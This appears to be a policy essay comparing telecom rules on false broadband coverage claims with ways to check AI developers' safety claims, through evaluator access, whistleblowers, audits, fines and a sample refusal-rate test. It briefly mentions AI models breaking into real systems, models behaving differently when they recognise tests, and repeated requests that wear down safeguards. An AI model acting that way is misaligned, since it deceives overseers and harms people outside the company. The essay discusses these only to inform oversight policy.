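Readers can't check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers speed up their own work. That reason is plausible, but the redaction also protects a commercial advantage. METR's role resembled NAD's when an advertiser shows it trade secrets, and the public still got an unfavourable conclusion from a reviewer that had seen the evidence.

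An advertiser in an NAD case has the burden of proof, so it loses if it withholds the evidence. By contrast, Anthropic could have refused METR access, and nobody would have drawn a formal conclusion from the refusal. Anthropic deserves some credit for granting it, but when outside evaluation is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide will tend to refuse.

On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic amended the filing for its planned sale of shares. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In the amended filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

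METR may have pushed Anthropic to amend its filing, as the dates suggest, but there is no direct evidence of this, and companies amend such filings for many reasons. Anthropic based its statement mainly on its expectations, whereas METR estimated a speed-up that had already happened. Investors could reasonably ask why Anthropic didn't rely on both. Because the statement is in a securities filing, they also have stronger legal remedies if it proves misleading than they would for a blog post.

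### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees often learn that a claim is wrong before anyone else does. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored concerns its staff had raised about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. California's complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of losing control of AI.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

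The Associated Press reported that the researchers disputed this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been told the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from openly disagreeing about safety.

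Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules said. A company is entitled to protect its model designs and customers' data, even from people with good intentions. But METR and other evaluators rely on employees to tell them which tests matter and which results look odd. If Korbak's account is accurate, other employees may now ask a lawyer before they answer an evaluator's question, whether or not OpenAI intended this.

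SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem. The list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who spots a misleading safety claim would be safer reporting it to the attorney general than to the evaluator checking it.

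Where the protection applies, it divides the burden of proof well. An employee who sues must show that their report contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them anyway for independent reasons. The largest developers must also let employees report concerns anonymously within the company and update them monthly on the report.

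### The White House commitment

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* at the White House. The commitment is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). The administration announced no means of enforcing it.

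The commitment's four points centre on independent audits and better internal controls. Companies agree to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outside assessors are to evaluate the companies, and an independent board-level committee is to review internal reports on the controls. Duball calls the requirements for these assessments broad.

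Independent audits could improve on inviting METR in occasionally. An auditor who returns every year can check whether a company fixed the faults it admitted last time, and directors who have read a critical report can't easily claim later that nobody told them. Their value will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditor, which records the auditor can see, and whether the public can read the findings. A company that quotes an audit it paid for should at least have to disclose the payment.

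Even a good audit wouldn't let outsiders dispute a claim. A resident who challenges the FCC's home broadband map can make a company prove its claim by a deadline. Nothing announced at the White House gives a customer, competitor or researcher a similar right. A university team that found a serious error in a developer's safety report could tell the company or the auditor, but neither would have to reply by a set date. Repeated errors wouldn't shift the burden of proof either, whereas under the rules for broadband grants, six disputed addresses can shift it for a whole neighbourhood.

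Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement "a start", and companies could add a complaints procedure later. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can already enforce the commitment, because a company that publicly promises independent audits and doesn't hold them may be deceiving people. This approach should work against a company that never hires an auditor. It would be much harder to use against one that hires a friendly auditor, gives it little access and publishes a favourable summary, since the company could say it had kept a very broadly worded promise. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with bad actors, but not the FTC.

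## What follows when a claim fails

In 2024, Jefferson County Cable, the Ohio company that claimed to serve homes it didn't, agreed to pay $10,000. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Jefferson County Cable TV Inc* (2024), the company listed nearly 1,500 false addresses in each of two filings, 18% of the total in the first and 23% in the second. Someone challenged one of these addresses in November 2022, but the company listed them all again the following March. It removed them on May 19, 2023, eleven weeks after the FCC began asking questions.

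The correction came just in time for the federal government's calculation in June 2023, which used the FCC's map to divide the BEAD broadband grants among the states. A few weeks later, it might have been too late to affect the result.

### What each remedy does

Withdrawing an advertisement protects people who haven't bought the product yet, but it does nothing for existing customers, who may not learn that the company has stopped making the claim.

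A correction can also help people who relied on the claim without buying anything, if it reaches them before they act. In 2018 a small internet company called BarrierFree told the FCC that it offered very fast broadband in areas with nearly 62 million people, which would have made it the country's fourth-largest provider by population covered, Telecompetitor reports. The FCC used the filing in a draft of its annual broadband report. Free Press, an advocacy group, noticed the error before the report was final, and the FCC raised its count of Americans without adequate broadband from 19.4 million to 21.3 million. If nobody had noticed, fining BarrierFree later would not have corrected any policy based on the lower number.

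Notifying customers matters most when they have something to undo. The FTC required Workado to email eligible customers about its settlement, so that they could stop relying on the detector. A hospital that learns its AI summaries contain more errors than advertised can check its patients' records, which a refund alone wouldn't prompt it to do.

Refunds can compensate people who paid too much, provided the company can find them and they reply, but refunds don't help a legislator who relied on a misleading risk report when voting.

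Record-keeping and compliance duties mainly protect future customers. Jefferson County Cable must train its staff every year, report any new breach within 15 days and send compliance reports to the FCC for two years. For a company of its size, these duties may well cost more than the $10,000.

Fines go to the government, and their main purpose is to discourage the next false claim.

Some settlements also make a company improve the service it oversold. In 2022 the internet provider Frontier committed $15 million to infrastructure in Wisconsin after the state investigated its speed advertising, according to Wisconsin DATCP's *AG Kaul, Secretary Romanski Secure $15 Million Agreement with Frontier Communications* (2022). Under a court order, an AI developer could add a safeguard it had advertised but never built, though it couldn't easily make its model "the safest".

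### Penalties in Australia and the United States

Telstra, Optus and TPG, Australia's three largest internet providers, promised to tell customers if their lines couldn't reach the speeds they were paying for, and to offer them a cheaper plan with a refund. The companies later admitted they had no adequate systems for keeping this promise. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued, and in 2022 the Federal Court ordered Telstra to pay A$15 million, Optus A$13.5 million and TPG A$5 million. The ACCC's *Telcos to pay a total of $33.5 million for misleading statements* says the false statements affected nearly 120,000 people.

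All three companies contacted affected customers to provide refunds. The court ordered Optus to contact those who hadn't replied or received a credit, and to offer them compensation within 120 days. A second attempt was sensible because people often ignore emails from their internet company.

These companies had already given the ACCC legally enforceable undertakings in 2017 to check customers' maximum speeds and warn those whose lines fell short. That remedy compensated some customers but did not produce a working system for the checks and warnings.

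Telstra was back in court over its cheaper brand, Belong. In October and November 2020 it moved 8,897 customers to a plan with a maximum upload speed of 20 Mbps, half what they had before, without telling them. The court fined Telstra A$18 million, according to the ACCC's *Telstra fined $18 million for misleading Belong customers over broadband speed claims*. According to the ACCC's *s87B Undertaking* (2025), the regulator sued in December 2022 and won in February 2025, and the court set the penalty that October, almost five years after the switch.

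The amounts in the American coverage cases are much smaller:

| Company | Conduct | Penalty | Penalty per customer or address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telstra, Optus and TPG | Failed to warn customers about slow lines as promised | A$33.5 million | About A$280 |
| Telstra (Belong) | Halved upload speeds without notice | A$18 million | About A$2,020 |
| Jefferson County Cable | Claimed nearly 1,500 addresses it couldn't serve | US$10,000 | About US$7 |
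| Frontier | Falsely said a challenger had accepted its claim to 1,066 addresses | Nearly US$288,000 | About US$270 |

Broadband Breakfast's *Frontier Agrees to Pay $288,000 Over Broadband Data Violations* (2024) reports that Frontier was penalized for telling the FCC, without evidence, that a Wisconsin state agency no longer disputed its coverage. That claim would have stopped the FCC from deciding the agency's challenges. Frontier is far bigger than Jefferson County Cable, but its conduct also deserved a heavier penalty because it interfered with the procedure for catching false claims.

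In 2020, the FCC proposed fining BarrierFree $163,912 for making inaccurate filings and responding poorly to the agency's orders. That is about a quarter of a cent for each person BarrierFree had claimed to cover. Verizon, T-Mobile and US Cellular paid nothing after the investigation into their mobile maps.

### Why the FTC usually can't fine a first deception

Under American law, a company's first deceptive advertisement usually carries no FTC fine. Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744* explains that the agency can seek civil penalties if an advertiser breaks a specific FTC rule or an order it has already agreed to. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's main method of recovering customers' money, ruling that the law behind it allowed the agency to stop misconduct but not to collect refunds or profits. The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route, in which it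 must first win an administrative case and then prove dishonesty or fraud in court.

States can fill some of this gap. When the FTC settled with Frontier over internet speeds in 2022, two California law enforcement agencies joined the case, and Frontier agreed to pay $8.5 million in civil penalties and costs, according to Next TV's *Frontier Pays Millions to Settle Complaint Over Internet Speeds*.

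The FTC also has a power, which it had rarely used, to seek a fine from a company that knowingly does something the agency has already found unlawful in a case against someone else. To establish that knowledge, it can send the company a notice describing the earlier findings. In 2023 it sent notices about substantiation to around 670 companies that marketed medicines, supplements and similar products (FTC, 2023). The notices warned of penalties of up to $50,120 per violation, a maximum that has since risen to $53,088.

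The notice lists advertising without a reasonable basis as an unlawful practice and applies to performance claims for any product, so the FTC could send it to AI developers. But the earlier finding that the practice is unlawful must come from a contested case, not a settlement, so the Workado order can't support a fine against another company. The FTC relies instead on older decisions, including its case against POM Wonderful.

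It is unclear how well these notices would hold up in court. FDA Law Blog's *The FTC Asserts Its Penalty Offense Authority (Again)* questions whether they are specific enough, because they cite decisions going back to 1974 without explaining how those cases relate to each recipient's conduct. The objection would be stronger for AI, since a chatbot company could reasonably argue that a decision about pomegranate juice gave it little guidance on benchmark scores, though the basic duty to have evidence is well known.

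### The Supreme Court's ruling on FCC fines

In 2024 the FCC fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect data on their customers' locations. Both companies paid, then argued that the FCC had violated their constitutional right to a jury. On June 4, 2026, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), eight of the nine justices upheld the FCC's procedure. They did so because the fines are not binding:

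- A company has no legal duty to pay when the FCC issues a fine under this procedure. It owes no interest and faces no penalty for refusing.
- If the company doesn't pay, the Justice Department may sue within five years, but it doesn't have to.
- The company can then have a jury trial, in which the government must prove its case as if the FCC had never found any facts.
- Until the company pays or a court orders it to, the FCC can't hold the fine against it in other proceedings. The FCC may reconsider the underlying facts, which the company can dispute again.

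The Court didn't decide whether AT&T and Verizon could get their money back. Justice Thomas agreed with this reading of the law for future cases but dissented because the carriers had received orders to pay within 30 days. It seems unfair to call those payments voluntary.

In its paper *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit, although trials are expensive and an unpaid fine can still hurt a company's reputation. The case concerned privacy, but the FCC used the same procedure to propose BarrierFree's fine for false coverage data. If a company refused to pay $163,912 today, the Justice Department would have to decide whether such a small sum justified a jury trial. The ruling doesn't cancel settlements like Jefferson County Cable's, but it strengthens the next company's position in negotiating one.

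### When a false claim still pays

Suppose an AI developer falsely announces that it has finished testing a model for help with biological weapons, and the claim lets it launch early and earn an extra $20 million. The authorities have a 10% chance of finding out, and the fine is $1 million. The expected fine is only $100,000, so the developer gains $19.9 million on average by lying. Even if the authorities were certain to find out, it would still gain $19 million.

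More generally, a false claim pays if the fine is smaller than the gain divided by the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed to cancel a $20 million gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | $20 million |
| 50% | $40 million |
| 10% | $200 million |
| 2% | $1 billion |

Making the developer give back its profit isn't enough either. If the authorities catch it only 10% of the time and make it repay the full $20 million when they do, it still keeps $18 million on average.

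The $1 million in this example is the maximum penalty for each violation of California's SB 53. The penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which is $1 million every 17.5 hours. OpenAI said in January 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion, or $1 million every 26 minutes. California might count several false statements as separate violations, but it would need twenty to offset the gain in the example, even if detection were certain.

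The European Union's AI Act sets a larger maximum fine. If the developer of a general-purpose model gives the European Commission misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million. A fine of that size would make a lie that earns the company $20 million unprofitable if the chance of detection is above about 3.3%.

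Telstra's Belong penalty also looks large enough to deter. The slower plan's wholesale price was A$7 less per customer each month, according to the ACCC's *Telstra found to have misled nearly 9000 Belong customers*. If all 8,897 customers had stayed for two years, Telstra would have saved about A$1.5 million. It had to pay a penalty of A$18 million, plus more than A$2.3 million to customers, a figure given in *Telstra fined $12 mln by Australia competition watchdog over internet speed claims* (2025). At those amounts, moving customers to the slower plan would have been worth it only if the chance of detection was below about 7%.

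These calculations leave out legal fees and damage to a company's reputation, which make lying less attractive. They also leave out the advantage of reaching customers before a competitor does, which for an AI developer could be worth more than the fine.

### When evidence expires

An accurate claim can become misleading when the service it describes changes. Telstra continued to describe the Belong customers' plan as offering 40 Mbps uploads after it had moved them to 20 Mbps, according to Information Age's *Telstra fined $18m for secret Belong NBN speed drop*.

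The FCC requires home broadband companies to date their coverage claims. Each regular filing describes a company's service as of June 30 or December 31. A corporate officer certifies the filing, and the company must correct any error within 30 days of discovering it.

A six-month schedule would be too slow for AI, since Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. Requiring a new test whenever the developer changes something that could affect the claim would make more sense. Such changes include a new model version, new safeguards, different tools or a lower default reasoning effort. A comparison with competitors would also need review when one of them released a new model. Each claim should give the exact version and the test date, and someone at the company should be responsible for removing it when the evidence no longer applies.

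A retest can be smaller than the original study, but a quick check may miss a real change. Suppose the failure rate rises from 3% in one version of a model to 6% in the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 750 independent trials of each version. A computer can easily grade that many short answers. If a clinician needs five minutes to check each one, checking the new version's answers alone will take more than 60 hours.

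A developer that can't afford to retest each new version can put its claim in the past tense. "Our model fails 3% of the time" needs new evidence when version 5 comes out, but "Version 4 failed 3% of our trials in June" stays true, so the old report can remain online.

### Whether heavy fines would discourage disclosure

The best argument against heavy penalties is that they fall hardest on the companies that publish the most. Suppose each factual statement in a safety report has a 1% chance of being materially wrong, independently of the others. A report with 20 statements has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, while a report with 200 has an 87% chance. If each error could cost millions, a company's lawyers would have good reason to prefer the shorter report. They would also worry about admissions like those in Anthropic's April risk report, because investigators could use them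 as evidence.

One response is to combine the fines with a duty to publish, like the one in SB 53. The Australian companies couldn't comply by saying nothing, because their undertakings required them to warn customers. But a developer can still say very little in a safety framework.

Another option is to protect companies that report their own mistakes. American aviation has protected pilots in this way since the 1970s. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal. A similar rule for AI could waive the fine if a developer made an honest mistake, corrected it promptly and told everyone who had received the original claim.

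The protection would need limits, or companies would confess only when they were about to be caught. Jefferson County Cable shouldn't qualify, because it corrected its filings after the FCC had begun its inquiry. A developer that disclosed a few incidents and hid the rest should get protection only for the ones it disclosed.

With those limits, large fines for deliberate lies needn't deter honest companies from making public claims. SB 53's $1 million cap most helps developers that can't use its good-faith exception.

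## How far the telecom record applies to AI

Vermont exposed weak coverage maps with one employee, six phones and a state-owned Prius. That was possible because of several features of mobile networks that AI may not share. Anyone who wants to apply telecom-style rules to AI developers' claims is relying on five premises:

1. The company making the claim can produce the evidence more cheaply than anyone else.
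2. The claim names something measurable.
3. Outsiders can repeat the test on the product that customers buy.
4. Somebody has a reason to challenge the claim.
5. Errors come to light in time for someone to correct them.

Not every rule needs all five. A duty to hold evidence before speaking depends mostly on who can get that evidence cheaply. A challenge procedure also needs outsiders who can and want to repeat the test. A correction is of little use if it comes after the harm.

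### Who can produce the evidence

Developers have a modest information advantage over outsiders when they make capability claims about a released model. ARC Prize can run its puzzle games on anyone's model, though only the developer knows how many versions it tried before publishing a score.

Safety evidence can cost outsiders far more than the roughly $3,000 that Vermont's phones cost, which Vermont didn't need Verizon to fund. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies measure use) and ran on credits that OpenAI paid for.

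A developer may have evidence for a claim and still be unable to show it to anyone. For example, a test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent contains questions, and sometimes answers, that nobody should publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that companies already withhold details of how they think people could misuse models to make such weapons.

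Substantiation has never required companies to publish their evidence, and both the FTC and NAD review it confidentially. Companies also show sensitive material to financial auditors and potential buyers, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Developers with secrets to protect should therefore still have evidence for their claims, though the reviewer needs to be chosen carefully. Secrecy does prevent the public from checking the reviewer's work, as with the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

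### Whether the claim is measurable

A score on ARC-AGI-3 with a named harness is about as measurable as a download speed. "Most intelligent" isn't, but neither was "best network".

AI safety has no standard unit like the megabits per second used for broadband speed. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal regulation, lists "No common measuring stick" as the first problem. It contrasts AI with nuclear facilities, which regulators sort into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says there is "little agreement around key risks and how they might arise". If people can't agree on which risks count, more testing won't produce a single figure for safety.

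This objection is serious for broad claims but weaker for narrow ones. Telecom regulators had to invent some of their measures too, such as Britain's peak-time median for broadband speed. A regulator could similarly prescribe how to measure a refusal rate or count the hours of skilled work needed to get past a safeguard. Developers might then train their models to do well on the official measure, so the regulator would have to keep changing the test questions.

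Broad claims such as "our model is safe" still fail this premise, and so do estimates of the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

### Whether outsiders can repeat the test

Outsiders can test a released AI model more easily than telecom testers could test a network. They can send the model thousands of questions without leaving the office, and they can test whether it refuses requests as easily as they can test its mathematics. They have to work quickly, though, because the developer may replace the model within weeks.

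Unreleased models are the main problem in applying the telecom record to AI. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months, and that model could harm people outside the company, whereas a carrier has no secret network that could hurt people who never signed up for it. Brundage and colleagues expect private information to become more important, partly because of this internal use. They also point out that someone testing only public products can't tell whether a company softened or withheld its bad results.

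A risk rating for a whole company has to cover the internal models its staff use, even if the developer rarely advertises them and so has few public claims about them to substantiate. The developer could support the rating by letting a few outsiders test those models. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers have found problems before release that developers then fixed. Those testers had access that the public lacked. Telecom offers little guidance on arranging such access, because a carrier's network is already open to the public. Financial auditing is probably a better model.

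### Whether anyone will challenge it

President Trump said the companies that signed the September accord are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That fairly describes Verizon and T-Mobile. It could also describe how AI developers treat each other's capability claims, since a company loses customers when a competitor exaggerates a benchmark score, though developers have rarely complained formally so far.

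AI companies have good reasons not to challenge each other's safety claims. If OpenAI told NAD that Anthropic's alignment tests prove little because models can recognise tests, Anthropic could file the same complaint about OpenAI. Both companies would also be telling their customers and Congress that nobody's safety tests can be trusted. Carriers were similarly quiet about practices the whole industry shared, even while they sued each other over other issues.

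The challenger doesn't have to be a competitor, though. The FCC lets any resident dispute its map, and if researchers and customers had a similar right, it would matter less if rivals didn't challenge each other. These challengers would have their own biases. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about AI catastrophes. Someone with that worry may well look harder for bad results. The rural carriers that challenged the Mobility Fund maps also had a motive, and the FCC dealt with it by running its own tests, which seems better than excluding every challenger with a motive.

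### Whether errors surface in time

Telecom regulators were often slow, but Telstra could still pay its Belong customers back years later. Most mistaken claims about AI capability also cause harm that can be repaired later. A company that buys a disappointing coding model loses some money and switches to another. Medical and other high-stakes uses are an exception, since a patient may suffer before anyone notices the fault.

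The first sign of the worst safety errors could be the disaster itself, such as an epidemic, which a court can't remedy with a refund. A substantiation rule helps a little, because the developer must gather its evidence before making a claim. Smaller incidents can also warn people in time, as when Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk after its models broke into real systems.

The biggest gap in the telecom comparison is that a rule about claims can't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model and saying nothing about its safety.

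### An illustration: "Our model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests"

This example combines elements of telecom regulation into one procedure. No regulator uses anything like it, and a regulator that adopted it would have to justify every number below.

If a developer wants to advertise that its model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests, an independent reviewer first establishes what the claim means. A request is "dangerous" if a full answer would give real help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, violent crime or fraud. The model "refuses" if its answer contains no useful help, whatever its tone. If a safeguard passes the question to a weaker model, the weaker model's answer counts. The developer must also state in the advertisement how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score 100%.

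Readers will probably expect the refusal rate to hold for each kind of danger, just as the judge in the Chatr case thought customers would expect fewer dropped calls in each city. But an overall rate can hide a lower rate in one category. Suppose a test has 9,900 requests about fraud and 100 about biological weapons, and the model refuses all the fraud requests but answers four of those about biological weapons. Its overall refusal rate is 99.96%, but its rate for biological weapons is only 96%. Each category therefore has to pass separately.

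Half the test requests come from real conversations, with personal details removed. Specialists write the other half, disguising the purpose of some. Rewordings of the same request count as one request. The reviewer draws the sample from a larger pool that the developer hasn't seen, so that the developer can't train on it.

Before it publishes the claim, the developer must test 10,000 requests in each category and find no more than four failures. With four failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.09%, just under the advertised 0.1%. With no failures, 3,000 requests would be enough by the 3/*n* rule. If an expert takes three minutes to check each answer, the 40,000 answers will take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person. A large developer can easily afford that. A smaller one could test 1,000 requests per category and advertise 99% instead if no category has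 more than four failures.

The claim expires when the developer changes the model or its safeguards. Even if neither changes, it expires after 90 days, because people keep inventing new ways around safeguards. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that audit findings include their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true.

An outsider can then shift the burden of proof back to the developer by finding six independent failures in one category, the same number that opened an area challenge in the federal broadband programme. Because a 99.9% claim allows one failure in a thousand, a critic who sent enough requests could find six failures in a model that meets the claim. The challenger must therefore get fresh requests from the reviewer's pool, send no more than 2,000 of them, and report every result. The developer then has 30 days to pass a new test in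 that category or drop the claim for it.

If the requests are independent and the grading is accurate, the odds in one category are as follows:

| True refusal rate | Chance that the developer passes its own test | Chance that a challenger finds six failures in 2,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 99.98% | 95% | Under 0.1% |
| 99.95% | 44% | Under 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 3% | 2% |
| 99.8% | Under 0.1% | 21% |
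| 99.5% | Under 0.1% | 93% |

A developer can therefore be confident of passing only if its model is clearly better than advertised. Outsiders can detect a model that has slipped to 99.5%, but will usually miss one at 99.8%.

The reviewer reads all the requests and answers but publishes only the grading rules and the number of failures in each category. A developer that won't show the reviewer its evidence can't use the claim, which is the main difference from voluntary evaluation.

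Parts of this could fit existing law. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that, under the FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy, a company could be deceiving people if it misrepresents how likely wrong outputs are. The same reasoning would probably apply to a refusal rate, which is also a statement about how often a model fails.

#### Where the procedure breaks down

People who want dangerous help often ask repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who tried 700 times would have about an even chance of getting an answer, and a simple program could make the attempts overnight. The advertisement would still be accurate, but a parent reading it might reasonably think it meant something more reassuring.

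The test population is also partly guesswork, because nobody has a complete list of dangerous requests. The FCC, by contrast, could divide the country into squares and know it had covered all of it. If someone publishes a new trick that works on most dangerous requests, the true refusal rate could fall from 99.9% to 50% in a day, long before the claim expires. The model may also refuse more readily when a prompt looks like a test, and including real conversations would only partly correct for that.

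Challengers also risk losing their accounts, because they have to send a developer thousands of requests about weapons and fraud. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith, and this procedure wouldn't work without it.

Finally, the percentage is calculated as if all failures in a category were equal, but one complete recipe for a pathogen could matter more than every other failure in the test. A developer could pass this procedure honestly and still have a model that it shouldn't release.

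### What the main policy positions assume

Much of the disagreement over AI policy comes down to which of the five premises people accept. Advocates don't usually put it that way, so this table is an interpretation of what each position needs to be true:

| Position | Developer has the cheapest evidence | Claims are measurable | Outsiders can repeat tests | Someone will challenge | Errors surface in time |
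|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing consumer law is enough | Accepts | Accepts for advertised claims | Mostly accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Standard disclosures | Accepts | Accepts for the facts disclosed | Accepts in part | Accepts, once the facts are public | Mostly accepts |
| Independent auditors | Accepts, but distrusts the developer's own account | Accepts, with expert judgement | Only with private access | Doubts, without auditors | Only with continuous checks |
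| Approval before release | Accepts | Accepts for hazards | Only with required access | Rejects | Rejects for the worst harms |

#### Existing consumer law

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, told senators in April 2026 that the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). He did not want the FTC to "become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*).

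Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, explained the thinking behind this approach in *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025* (2025). Giving his personal views, he said that competition motivates sellers to provide truthful information and that markets "typically do not lend themselves to top-down solutions". In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026), however, he supported narrow rules that rest on strong evidence and solve "a clearly defined market failure".

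This position works well for most capability claims, and Workado is a good example. It is less convincing for safety claims about internal models, where customers can't run the test and rivals prefer not to complain. That looks a lot like the market failure Mufarrige asks for.

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is a different kind of sceptic, who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and would normally rely on existing laws for each industry. Lorica sees some sense in making developers evaluate an internal model before they use it to build the next one, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model was safe enough. None of the other positions yet includes a very good answer to these questions.

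#### Standard disclosures

Supporters of disclosure want developers to publish comparable facts so that buyers, journalists and regulators can react. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would require developers to publish a model's intended uses and restrictions, its risk assessments, the role of outside assessors, and the steps taken to reduce risk. These requirements are close to those in the state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that existing frameworks largely agree on this kind of transparency but differ on matters such as how fast companies must report incidents.

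This approach has the advantage of not requiring a unit of safety, since a developer can accurately state which tests it ran even if nobody agrees on what they prove. The approach's weak point is enforcement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement of California's SB 53 will depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions" of the state's attorney general. The Midas Project ran into this problem with its complaint about OpenAI because it couldn't see the company's records.

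#### Independent auditors

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 on the idea that AI companies shouldn't "grade their own homework" (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, AVERI and its collaborators propose that auditors check a developer's safety and security claims using private information. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal models, computer security and decision-making, because a good test of one model can miss a danger elsewhere. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

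- **Level 1** matches the best current practice, and is the proposed starting point for advanced AI in general.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more private information and relies less on the company's word. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** aren't feasible yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage called the difficulty of ruling out deception the "Volkswagen problem" in a published conversation (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them.

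These levels would be useful even before anyone reaches the top ones, because a reader could tell a thorough audit from a quick look at company paperwork. Companies would have to disclose what they pay their auditors, and standard terms would stop them shopping around for a lenient auditor. AVERI's group also wants a body to supervise the auditors. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have some stake in the proposal but also experience of the work.

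The White House accord uses the word "auditor" but lacks most of these protections. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, but that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord for not defining who qualifies as an assessor or what independence means, so a firm could help design a company's safeguards and then approve them. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the criticism is correct.

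Congress has considered making audits compulsory. IAPP's *A view from DC* says the Great American AI Act would require large developers to undergo audits twice a year and would protect the auditors from some liability. It says states would license the auditors, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says a federal AI standards centre would. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* says another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have Congress's watchdog report each year on whether auditors remain independent of the companies they audit.

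Frequent audits address outdated claims, but twice-yearly audits could still have missed the entire ten-week life of Claude Fable 5.1. Auditors also depend on the same imperfect tests as everyone else. They can establish that a company ran a test properly much more easily than that the test measures deception.

#### Approval before release

People who want approval before release think it is too dangerous to wait for errors to surface. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on December 4, 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators in September discussed a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

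One part of the Senate discussions closely resembles substantiation. The commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Developers would have to provide that proof whether or not they had advertised anything.

Other proposals go only part of the way. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked the Senate for binding, government-written standards and mandatory independent audits. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Senator Mark Warner's bill would give the government access to advanced models for testing, but it wouldn't require developers to get government approval before release or to fix the problems testing found. That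 would solve the problem of access to unreleased models but leave the release decision to the company.

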